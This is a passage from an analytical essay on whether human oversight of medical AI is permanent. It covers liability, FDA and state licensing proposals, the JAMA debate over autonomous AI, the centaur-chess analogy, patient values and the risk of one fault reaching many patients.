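Toro-Tobon and his colleagues argue that "clinician in the loop" has moved responsibility for the safety of AI from developers to doctors. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs, which leaves busy doctors to guarantee the safety of systems they did not build and often can't inspect. An older legal rule could shift even more responsibility to doctors. In most American states, the maker of a prescription drug or device can meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. If courts apply this rule to AI, a developer could defend itself by showing that it told the doctor about the system's weaknesses.

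This argument fits the retinal screening software, whose maker accepts liability for results that no doctor interprets. A company that doesn't want that liability has a reason to keep requiring a doctor's signature, even if the doctor's review achieves little.

Responsibility shifts only partly to the clinician for a tool like the one in the thyroid case. The tool analyses ultrasound images, so it fails the first of the FDA's criteria and remains a device, and its maker has duties to the regulator and may be liable for defects. The shift is greatest where no regulator has examined the software, which makes the clinician the main safeguard for some of the least tested products. Toro-Tobon and his colleagues give two examples of such software, the risk scores that hospitals develop for their own emergency departments and the general-purpose language models that doctors use in primary care.

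### Price's alternative

In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, Price (2026) writes that bodies such as the FDA can do some of the work of governing medical AI centrally, that hospitals must do some locally because a product may perform differently in each place, and that the individual clinician does the rest. He argues that the clinician now has far more of this work than she can manage.

The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* describes an algorithm that detected pneumonia well on X-rays from the hospital that developed it but failed at other hospitals, because it had learned to recognise features of the original hospital's surroundings. A doctor looking at one X-ray at a time would struggle to discover this, but a hospital could do so by comparing the algorithm's results with confirmed diagnoses. The doctor would also find it hard to detect racial bias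 from her own patients. The racial make-up of the data was disclosed for fewer than 5% of the AI systems that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020.

For now, Price wants regulators and hospitals to give reviewing clinicians a clear and limited job, with training and continued monitoring. In the longer term, he wants developers to test AI systems with minimal clinician oversight, so that the systems can work safely in places with little medical expertise. Experts would then audit random samples of the results. One of his reasons is that AI may be most valuable where specialists are scarcest, and a system that needs a specialist's supervision to be safe can't help there.

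Price's case against relying on the individual clinician is strong, and the low catch rates in the experiments support it. His alternative is less secure. Small and poorly funded hospitals often lack the staff to test AI, as he acknowledges, so they may hand the work back to their clinicians. Random audits also find rare errors slowly. Neither the FDA nor a hospital committee could have known that one woman was taking ibuprofen for her knee. Finding out such things would fit the clear and limited job that Price wants clinicians to have.

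### Licences and fees

American states decide who may practise medicine and make it an offence to practise without a licence. Under federal law, a pharmacy may supply a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner licensed to prescribe it. Software can't ordinarily hold such a licence, so a company that wants its AI to prescribe needs either a clinician to authorise the prescriptions or a waiver like Utah's.

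A licence shows that its holder has passed examinations and worked under supervision, and it gives the state a person to discipline. These are good reasons to require a licence, but they don't show that the holder must be human. Price notes that doctors may also want to stay in control to protect their job security and prestige, whatever the effect on accuracy.

Payment also keeps clinicians involved, because American insurers mostly pay for services that a licensed clinician provides or supervises. A company whose AI treats patients without a clinician can usually bill only the patient. The Cicero Institute, a Texas think tank that favours autonomous AI, complains in its model bill, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), that this leaves companies to charge patients directly or sell their products to existing providers. Nolla, for example, charges patients in Utah directly through a monthly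 acne subscription.

Payers can make exceptions without changing who counts as a provider. Since 2021, the American billing system has had a code for retinal photographs that software analyses by itself, and Medicare pays clinics for this analysis. A fixed annual payment for each patient would reverse the incentive, because a clinic would keep whatever it saved on clinicians' time.

As a useful side effect, paying for clinicians' time limits how much care anyone can bill for, because a doctor can see only so many patients a day. Software has no such limit. Axios' *AI doctors without guardrails* (2026) reports a projection by the research firm PitchBook that extra diagnoses and demand due to AI will add $5.9 trillion to American medical costs by the late 2030s. A forecast that far ahead is very uncertain, but insurers have reason to be cautious about paying for each decision an AI makes.

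### Routes to letting AI act alone

The most direct way to take clinicians out of prescribing would be to change the federal rule on prescriptions. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) describes the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, which would let AI systems prescribe without a human signature. The bill would count an AI system as a practitioner if the state concerned had authorised it to prescribe and the FDA had cleared or approved it. Congress was considering the bill in 2025. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

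Bressman and colleagues think independent practice by AI may still be unrealistic, but they want broader clinical systems to be licensed instead of regulated as devices. The FDA has cleared over 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks, and its approach suits a product that does one thing and comes from one company. A language model can do many things, and different companies may have built it, adapted it and added software to it.

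Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* sets out a proposal, not yet adopted, for licensing AI systems. A system would pass an equivalent of doctors' board examinations and then complete a supervised "residency" at an accredited health system. Its licence would specify which tasks it could do, for which patients and with how much autonomy. It would take updated tests every year, and a board could put it on probation or suspend it.

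Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel made a related proposal in *JAMA* in 2026. IOMC's *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026) reproduces their opening argument that the shortage of clinicians creates an urgent demand for AI that decides without review of each case. Bergman and his colleagues conclude that general-purpose systems that keep changing need a licence based on continuing clinical evaluation. Their proposal too has no legal force, but it has already influenced the FDA.

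A licence alone doesn't determine who is responsible when the AI harms someone. A doctor who loses her licence loses her living, whereas a company could withdraw one product and apply for a licence for the next. Penn LDI reports that Bressman and colleagues would hold the supervising clinician and the institution liable for higher-risk tasks or under a restricted licence, and would shift liability to developers as the AI gained autonomy. This would be fairer to clinicians than the present position in one respect, because they would not answer for decisions they no longer made. But a supervising clinician would still be liable for the riskiest tasks, so she would face the endocrinologist's dilemma where it matters most.

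The FDA is considering whether it could do something similar within device regulation. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper that cites Bergman and his colleagues, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Under the paper's approach, the FDA would grade each function by how independently it acts, up to full autonomy, and by how much harm a wrong output could do. An AI that on its own prescribed antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection would rank below one that on its own started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Products would go through standard tests and then, where the risk justified it, trials in increasingly realistic settings. The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

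That exchange would suit companies, which could earn money while they gathered evidence. It would also mean that patients encountered some errors before anyone had measured how common they were. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks the monitoring may require new legal powers and observes that the FDA has been reluctant to make such exchanges in practice. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper changes no policy and leaves open whether the agency has the authority for these ideas. Comments closed on 19 October, and patients, providers and companies had sent in hundreds, as Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

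The Cicero Institute's model bill would go furthest. Version 2.0, from 17 August 2026, would have a state license companies as a new kind of healthcare provider. With the right level of licence, a company's AI could diagnose patients, order tests and prescribe any drug except controlled substances, without a person supervising each case. A company would normally spend two years under a provisional licence and then have to show that its AI met or exceeded "human benchmarks". The Cicero Institute doesn't require the humans in the benchmark to have help from AI, so they could be clinicians working without it.

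Some of the details favour companies more than the bill's emphasis on accountability suggests:

- If the state fails to decide on a complete application in time, the company receives a temporary licence automatically once it swears that it meets the minimum requirements.
- A new rule that materially restricted what licensed AI may do would need six of the nine votes on an advisory board. Only four members would have to be clinicians, and four others could block the rule.
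- Companies would have to keep a copy of each version of their system for audits, but not of parts they can't access, such as another firm's language model. An auditor might then be unable to reconstruct the decision that harmed a patient.
- During the provisional period, limits on location and patient numbers would not apply to consenting patients with several chronic conditions if a physician referred them. They may need care most, but mistakes are also likely to harm them most.

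The bill would also stop private insurers from refusing to pay for necessary care solely because a licensed AI provided it, and would limit damages for pain and suffering during the provisional period. Patients would keep the right to seek care from a human clinician.

Its central legal idea is that AI care is a professional service, which states regulate, rather than a device, which the FDA regulates. The bill compares such care to tests that laboratories develop for their own use. The comparison has some legal support, because in 2025 a federal court in Texas rejected the FDA's attempt to regulate those tests as devices. But trained staff perform laboratory tests. The FDA's guidance also treats software that advises patients as a device, and a state can't exempt that software from federal law by calling it a service.

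A model bill has no effect until a legislature passes it. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which circulates model bills among state legislators, has posted a nearly identical text, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, as a draft from one of its members. A draft becomes official ALEC policy only if the group's legislators approve it.

### Reasons and assumptions

If AI became more reliable and its makers accepted liability, only some of these rules would lose their purpose. The table lists the reason for each rule and the assumptions behind it.

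| Rule | Reason behind it | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| FDA exemption | Independent judgement can catch bad advice | The clinician has the time and skill to check |
| Article 14 | Someone must be able to notice a failing system and stop it | The overseer can recognise the failure |
| Malpractice law | Injured patients need redress, and clinicians need a reason to take care | A person made the decision |
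| State licensing | Patients need proof of competence, and the state needs someone to discipline | The practitioner is human |
| Payment for clinicians' services | Insurers need to know who provided the care | Care takes a clinician's time |

Payment rules are the easiest of these to change, as the billing code for retinal screening shows. Licensing and malpractice law could achieve much of their purpose if the AI had to pass tests and its maker had to carry insurance, although a fine may deter a large company less than losing a licence deters a doctor. Article 14 gives a lasting reason to keep humans in authority over the system, but not to have them approve every case. The FDA's exemption, however, depends on a clinician's judgement in each case, and it fails in a clinic where nobody has time for that.

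Of these rules, malpractice law comes closest to requiring the doctor to ask the woman with high blood pressure what else she is taking. A competent doctor asks this before prescribing lisinopril, and one who doesn't may be held liable. The doctor could satisfy the other rules by reading the proposal, finding it consistent with the record and signing it.

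## The arguments over whether human direction is permanent

Legislatures and insurers could rewrite any of these rules. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a much-debated *JAMA* essay from August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla urged them to prepare. They argued that AI working alone will probably soon do much of medicine's mental work better than doctors, including doctors who use AI. Ranji answered this essay with the results of the Kenyan trial.

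### The argument in *JAMA*

Emanuel and colleagues first argue that AI already equals or outperforms licensed physicians at five tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes some of their evidence. In 159 simulated consultations, physician raters approved of how the AI system AMIE drew out the patient's complaint 97% of the time, compared with 50% for human doctors. OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of the 302 cases they reviewed.

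They then argue that the gap will widen, because AI is improving quickly while physicians risk losing their skills. It is hard to dispute that AI is improving, since newer models have already replaced most of those in the studies. The loss of skill is much less certain, given the colonoscopy results from Norway and Japan.

The most contested step is the claim that adding a weaker partner lowers performance. Emanuel and colleagues cite the meta-analysis of 106 experiments and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. They attribute this partly to algorithm aversion, the tendency to override an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. About 75% of studies of algorithm aversion have found it, and it is strongest among experts. In an interview, Southwick's *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), Emanuel says that doctors correcting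 an AI that is right 99.9% of the time would be more likely to introduce errors than to find them. By the break-even condition, a doctor who caught four in ten of that AI's errors would improve its results only if they wrongly changed fewer than about one in 2,500 of its correct proposals.

Emanuel and colleagues conclude that autonomous AI will probably be ready for "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030. It was ready for retinal screening, a narrow task, in 2018. The prediction has less support for general diagnosis, where nobody has shown that AI is right 99.9% of the time. A less accurate AI can be better than doctors on average and still miss things that they notice, and the two GPT-4 trials suggest that a better way for doctors and AI to work together can change the result considerably. So although studies often find that adding a doctor makes results worse, this is not inevitable.

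The essay also treats old evidence inconsistently. It dismisses a meta-analysis that found no clear advantage for AI because 80 of its 83 studies used older versions of ChatGPT, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). Discounting older models is reasonable in a forecast, but most of the 106 experiments that Emanuel and colleagues rely on tested even older kinds of AI. They make an exception for radiology, where they think doctors and AI work best together because AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors.

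They also acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations, and that a few recent studies found physicians did as well as AI or better, for example in diagnosing intermittent atrial fibrillation. They add that AI still behaves unpredictably when testers try to mislead it, and that robots can't yet perform surgery or deliver babies on their own. Emanuel told Southwick that the lack of regulatory, liability and payment rules is holding back the trials with real patients that are needed to support the argument.

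Neal and Vinod Khosla, two of the essay's authors, could profit if its argument succeeds. Neal runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and his father Vinod has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. *Insights from Anjana Sharma, MD, MAS* suggests that readers might see this as the strongest possible conflict of interest. The oncologist Vinay Prasad replies that most essays in *JAMA* come from people who profit from what they recommend, and says he would welcome a rebuttal to every such article from someone without a conflict. The Khoslas' interests are a good reason to check which studies the essay leaves out, but they don't make its arithmetic wrong.

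### What happened in chess

Emanuel and colleagues suggest that medicine could follow the course of chess. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. For some years afterwards, a team of one person and one computer, known as a centaur, could beat a computer alone. By 2017, according to Medical Economics' account of their essay, computers alone had overtaken the best centaurs.

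The centaurs' lead may have been modest even at its height. The University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a strong chess program to judge 850 performances by centaurs from 2005 to 2008 and about as many by computers alone. Centaurs took 85 of the top 100 places when performances were ranked by how often the moves matched the program's choice, but they did slightly worse than the computers when ranked by the average size of their errors.

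According to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), the human partner in centaur chess usually decided which program to follow when several disagreed, rather than adding their own chess judgement. A program now makes that choice too. A doctor whose job was to choose between two AI systems' opinions could lose that job in the same way.

People still direct computers in correspondence chess, in which players have days to consider each move. Jon Edwards, who won the world championship, said in American Chess Magazine's *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023) that the new ideas and long-term manoeuvres in his recent games were "human inspired and directed". But 119 of the 136 games in that championship were draws. The chess blog 200 Open Games (2023) counts only three of the other 17 as genuine wins, two of them each decided by a single blunder, including one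 in which Edwards's opponent gave him a knight for nothing. The draws suggest that a person can go on directing a computer after direction has largely stopped affecting the result, though they don't prove that Edwards added nothing, because a worse director might have lost.

Medicine differs from chess in several ways, not all of which favour doctors. A chess program learns the result of every game, but a doctor who wrongly reassures a patient with a headache may never hear what happened. Slow or missing feedback makes it harder for both AI and doctors to improve, and for anyone to tell which is better. Emanuel concedes that nobody knows exactly how often doctors misdiagnose patients.

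A chess program also has complete and accurate information about the position, while a patient's record is often incomplete and inaccurate. A commenter on Prasad's article argues that whenever AI has beaten physicians, a human expert had already assembled and checked the case. Systems such as AMIE, which interview the patient themselves, are a partial exception. In an ordinary clinic, someone has to question and examine the patient, although nurses, sensors and better records could supply more of this information without a doctor's direction.

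The difference most likely to last is that the rules of chess fix the goal, while patients can choose theirs. The woman with high blood pressure can accept a reading of 145 because she dislikes feeling dizzy. Chess therefore gives reason to worry about human review of well-defined tasks, but it doesn't show who should decide what a treatment is for.

### The case for keeping doctors

The American Medical Association (AMA) bases its answer on physicians' responsibilities rather than their tasks. The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) states that the aim is "not to preserve every task physicians perform today". It lists five lasting responsibilities: human connection, clinical judgement, leading changes in medical practice, overseeing technology and training future physicians. The strongest version of this argument is that someone who understands medicine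 has to decide where AI can be trusted and step in when it fails a particular patient, and a trial in which AI diagnosed more accurately than physicians would not refute that.

The AMA's June 2026 policies are more specific. They require AI tools for diagnosis, prescribing and managing care to be "used at the direction of the treating physician", according to Pierce in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. This is close to the direction model. The AMA also says AI should assist and not make decisions autonomously, which would rule out much of what Utah is testing.

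The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, similarly said in a 2024 paper that AI should "complement and not supplant" clinicians' decisions (reproduced in Centor, Daneshvar and Pandita's *Annals On Call*, 2024). In an August 2026 ethics paper, the College also argued that AI can't be accountable to patients, appreciate their values over time or form a therapeutic alliance with them, according to Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026). Greater accuracy alone would not answer these objections.

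Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, expects a market with two tiers. Emanuel and colleagues summarise his book *A Giant Leap* as predicting that AI-aided physicians will provide the highest tier of care and AI alone the "economy class". On this view, a good doctor adds judgement in complex cases and a relationship that patients value, while AI supplies more knowledge than she could remember. If Emanuel and colleagues are right about the five tasks, however, AI alone would provide better medicine than AI-aided physicians.

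Wachter is less committed to the ranking in his interview for Tradeoffs' *We can't afford all these humans* (2026). He compares basic AI care to a seat in coach and says that people who pay extra for a human may get "no greater clinical outcomes". He expects AI to handle the daily management of blood pressure, diabetes and cholesterol, perhaps with a doctor available for complex patients. He also worked with Emanuel on the proposal to license autonomous AI, so he is not defending human direction as permanent.

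*The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (McDaniels, 2026) describes a commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in which Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard argue that the clinician's lasting role is "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty". They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at diagnosing written cases. But choosing a treatment also means choosing which risks a particular patient should take, and clinical trials often exclude people with several illnesses or unusual goals. A good doctor may therefore depart from the technically correct answer, and someone must take responsibility for that decision.

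### Whose values, and who answers for them

A patient's values are a permanent reason for human authority, but primarily for the patient's own. Better AI might learn what the woman with high blood pressure cares about by asking her. It might also remember her answers for longer than a clinic where she sees a different doctor each year, which would weaken the College's point about appreciating values over time. But even a perfect prediction of what she would choose isn't her consent. If she couldn't decide for herself, a relative or another lawful representative, who need not be a clinician, could speak for her.

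A clinician may still help her work out what she wants. She has never had a stroke, so she may not know how much dizziness she would accept to avoid one. AI can also do some of this. The bioethicist John Lantos, who had a dangerous heart rhythm, asked ChatGPT to explain his prognosis first optimistically and then pessimistically, and found it more helpful than his doctors. Many patients, unlike Lantos, would not know what to ask.

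Someone also has to choose the values built into the advice. In KevinMD's *Gradually, then suddenly* (2026), Wachter imagines a $50,000 Alzheimer's drug that slows the disease by three months and has a 1% risk of causing a brain bleed. Whether an AI suggests the drug depends on how its owner, which may be a hospital or an insurer, weighs the cost and the risk against the three months. A doctor who disagrees can still tell the patient about the drug. New institutions could do part of this job by publishing the weightings and giving patients a say in them, but a patient would still need some way to learn that the default didn't suit her. The best argument for keeping a clinician involved is that she can take the patient's side against the AI's owner, although many clinicians work for that owner.

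Accountability is harder to assess because it can mean several things. If it means compensation, a company with enough insurance can provide it, as Digital Diagnostics has offered to do for retinal screening. *The Guessing Machine* says that AMIE is not allowed to practise because nobody would know whom to blame for its mistakes. Legislation could settle who is to blame even if AMIE's medical ability did not improve.

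Besides the question of compensation, Parsons and Rodman argue that a clinician who will have to answer for the result weighs the options differently from a system with nothing to lose, and that one who expects to see the patient again also thinks about preserving the relationship. This is plausible, but a personal stake can also distort judgement, as when an endocrinologist who fears a lawsuit orders biopsies that her patients would be better off without. Researchers could test whether accountable clinicians make better decisions, and if AI alone made better ones, the stake would be a poor reason to prefer the clinician.

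Parsons and Rodman hold that a clinician owns a decision only if she "still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in the outcome, a condition that also excludes much of current practice. A doctor who spends 30 seconds on each proposal has a stake in the outcome but isn't reasoning about the decision. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter recalls Michelle Mello asking whether it is fair to sue a physician for trusting an AI that had been right the last 20 times. Parsons and Rodman's argument therefore supports having clinicians direct treatment much more strongly than it supports having them only sign for it.

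Even after compensation is settled, a patient may want a person who can explain what happened and change what happens next. A hospital's medical director could do this for a system that she chose and monitors, even if she had not approved the individual decision. A human, probably one with clinical training, would then remain answerable for the system but not for each prescription.

### What patients want

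The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, asked Owens whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. Most people today would probably say no. But there is little direct evidence about what they would choose if AI alone had proved safer, and the studies don't all support Whyte's side.

The College's ethics paper cites survey data in which nearly 60% of Americans were uncomfortable with a physician relying on AI in their care, as Psychiatric Times reports. The survey question was about doctors who use AI, so the result is as much a problem for the AMA's vision of AI-assisted physicians as for autonomous care.

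Townsend, Hodge and colleagues (2025), in *Cautious optimism*, asked 20 people in the United Kingdom for their views on medical AI in interviews or long questionnaires. They deliberately sought a varied group, and 17 participants placed themselves in at least one minority or marginalised group. As an example, the researchers described a system that questions emergency patients and measures their vital signs, after which a practitioner approves, changes or rejects its findings. Participants were cautiously optimistic, but all worried about some kind of harm, such as loss of autonomy, alienation or lower standards of care. They thought regulators were mainly responsible for preventing such harm. Twenty people can't represent the country, but their answers suggest that people can want protection from AI without wanting a doctor to approve everything it does.

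People also don't always find human clinicians more caring than AI. *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* (Topol, 2026) cites a review of 15 studies. In 13 of them, patients rated text conversations with AI as more empathetic than those with clinicians. But these conversations were in text, which removes most of what a doctor can offer in person. In The Star's *AI is making doctors answer a question* (2026), the neurologist Lee Schwamm says patients with serious diseases need someone to look them in the eye and explain how long they may have to live.

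That need may last, but meeting it doesn't always require the doctor who would otherwise direct treatment. Prasad estimates that an oncologist spends perhaps 5% of the week discussing the end of life, and says a palliative care doctor or a nurse could have some of those conversations. A nurse with a good bedside manner who visited a patient at home might provide more comfort than a specialist in a cold office.

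Price will also affect what people choose. Wachter asks whether patients would pay an extra $5,000 a year for insurance to hear a cancer diagnosis from a person rather than a bot. He warns doctors against assuming that their relationship with patients is sacred, and tells KevinMD that patients' behavior will settle the question. Preferences could change as people get used to AI, or after a widely reported death. Emanuel himself expects the public to forgive a death caused by a machine less readily than one caused by a person. If some patients continue to prefer human care, that would justify keeping it available to them, as the Cicero Institute's model bill would do, but not requiring it for everyone.

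### Unusual cases and physical care

In Advisory Board's *AI and physicians*, Jolene Ackerson, a consultant and former physician assistant in a neurological intensive care unit, describes patients who didn't seem right to her even though their scans and scores showed no change. She acted on her instinct, and says that deferring to the data would have led to a different outcome each time. Studies based on written cases miss such moments, which is a real limitation. But a clinician is more likely to remember the times her instinct was right, and nobody counted the times it led to a needless scan.

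Better AI could weaken this reason for human direction. Schwamm told The Star that AI depends on the data it receives and can't itself extract information from the patient. Systems that watch and listen might eventually detect some of what Ackerson saw. Wachter thinks that patients with many interacting diseases are probably beyond today's AI, but not forever. Until then, unusual cases need a clinician, and the AI has to recognise them as unusual and refer them.

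Referral has a drawback that accuracy figures don't measure. Wachter points out that if AI takes the easy patients, a primary care doctor may spend all day on difficult ones, and the mental load would be almost impossible to bear. She would also lose the ordinary cases that taught her to recognise an unusual one. A health system could respond with longer appointments and regular practice without AI, but it would have to spend some of the money that AI had saved.

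Physical care still requires people, but they may not have to direct it. A surgeon who finds unexpected bleeding has to decide and act at almost the same moment, so the judgement is hard to separate from the manual work. In other procedures the two may be separable. Wachter suggests that a high school student could probably learn to perform a colonoscopy with an AI-enabled instrument. Gastroenterologists would dispute that, since the doctor also has to avoid perforating the bowel, but a less highly trained person could plausibly do more procedures under an AI's guidance. Better robots might eventually replace even that person.

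### One fault, many patients

A doctor's false belief about a drug affects only her own patients, but the same error in a widely used AI system can affect everyone it treats. Suppose 10,000 doctors each treat 100 patients with a drug, and each doctor has an independent 1% chance of being wrong about the dose. About 100 doctors will be wrong, so about 10,000 patients will get the wrong dose. If one AI treats all million patients and has the same 1% chance of being wrong, the expected number of wrong doses is the same, but there is a 1% chance that all million patients get the wrong dose.

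Bias can spread in the same way. Wachter cites a study from Atlanta in which white emergency patients received more pain medicine than Black patients with the same fracture. He tells Tradeoffs that an AI that learned from such records could repeat the pattern everywhere, but he also thinks AI is better placed than people to find and reduce bias.

More accurate AI makes such a fault less likely, but a fault that does occur can still reach everyone at once. Hospitals could limit the damage by introducing updates gradually, using systems from more than one company and comparing results across many patients. Checking a sample of cases is also much better at catching a shared fault than isolated errors. Suppose every affected patient gets the same wrong dose, physicians check a random 1% of cases, and they recognise the error a third of the time. There is then about a 96% chance that someone will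 catch it by the thousandth affected patient. But if reviewers share the false belief behind the AI's advice, they will miss the fault whether they check a sample or approve every case.

Protecting against a repeated fault therefore requires people with the authority to stop the system, such as a hospital board or a regulator, and clinicians who can investigate what went wrong. It also requires people who can take over. Emanuel, a prominent advocate of autonomous care, told Southwick that hospitals will need skilled doctors who don't depend on AI when a power failure or cyberattack shuts down their computers. Better medical reasoning by AI would not remove that need. A hospital would have to pay those doctors to keep practising, even if AI normally did most of the work.

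### Three claims, different evidence

The arguments bear very differently on the three claims that people can make by calling human oversight transitional.

| Argument | Ending case-by-case review | Ending clinicians' direction | Ending all human authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The *JAMA* essay | Supports it where AI alone is reliably better | Supports it only where clinicians' instructions make care worse | Gives no support |
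| Patients' values | Compatible, if patients have set the goals | Compatible, if patients can set goals without a clinician | Opposes it |
| Accountability | Opposes it only where a clinician truly reasons about each case | Opposes it unless someone else can answer for the goals and limits | Opposes it |
| Trust and preference | Opposes imposing it on unwilling patients | Opposes imposing it on unwilling patients | Opposes it for as long as people want human control |
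| Unusual cases | Opposes it for cases AI can't handle | Opposes it for those cases, for now | Little bearing |
| Physical care | Little bearing outside procedures | Opposes it where hands and judgement are inseparable, for now | Little bearing |
| Repeated faults | Compatible, with good monitoring | Opposes losing the clinicians who could take over | Opposes it |

Case-by-case review could therefore end while clinicians still direct goals and limits. The woman with high blood pressure and her doctor might agree on a target of 145, rule out thiazides because of her gout, and set the highest dose of lisinopril the software could use. The software would then adjust the dose without approval from either of them, and refer her back to the doctor if her potassium rose or she reported new symptoms. The doctor would still have asked why the pressure was high and learned about the ibuprofen. A plan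 made for one patient would leave the doctor more real control than limits written once for everyone in the clinic.

The experiments Emanuel and colleagues cite mostly measure how well people and AI do a task whose goal somebody has already set, so they don't count against this arrangement. The AMA's position is less clear. Software that works within limits set for one patient might count as "used at the direction of the treating physician", but it would also decide each dose autonomously. The AMA would have to decide whether it objects to physicians no longer directing the software or to their no longer approving each dose.

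The argument of the *JAMA* essay could still apply to some kinds of direction. A weaker partner can do harm at the start of a task as well as at the end, as Lopez and colleagues found with misleading lists of diagnoses. If AI becomes reliably better than doctors at working out why a patient's blood pressure is high, a doctor who tells it which causes to consider may only hinder it. She would do better to tell it what the patient wants and add facts missing from the record.

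Patients might eventually give the AI that information themselves. Some already direct their own care in small ways, as Lantos did when he chose how ChatGPT should explain his prognosis. If they do, whether clinicians keep directing care will depend less on who diagnoses better than on whether patients can set goals and challenge an insurer's defaults without a clinician's help. A confident patient with a simple condition may manage this long before the 81-year-old man with atrial fibrillation does. The older man may always want a doctor with him when he weighs the risk of a stroke against the risk of a bleed.
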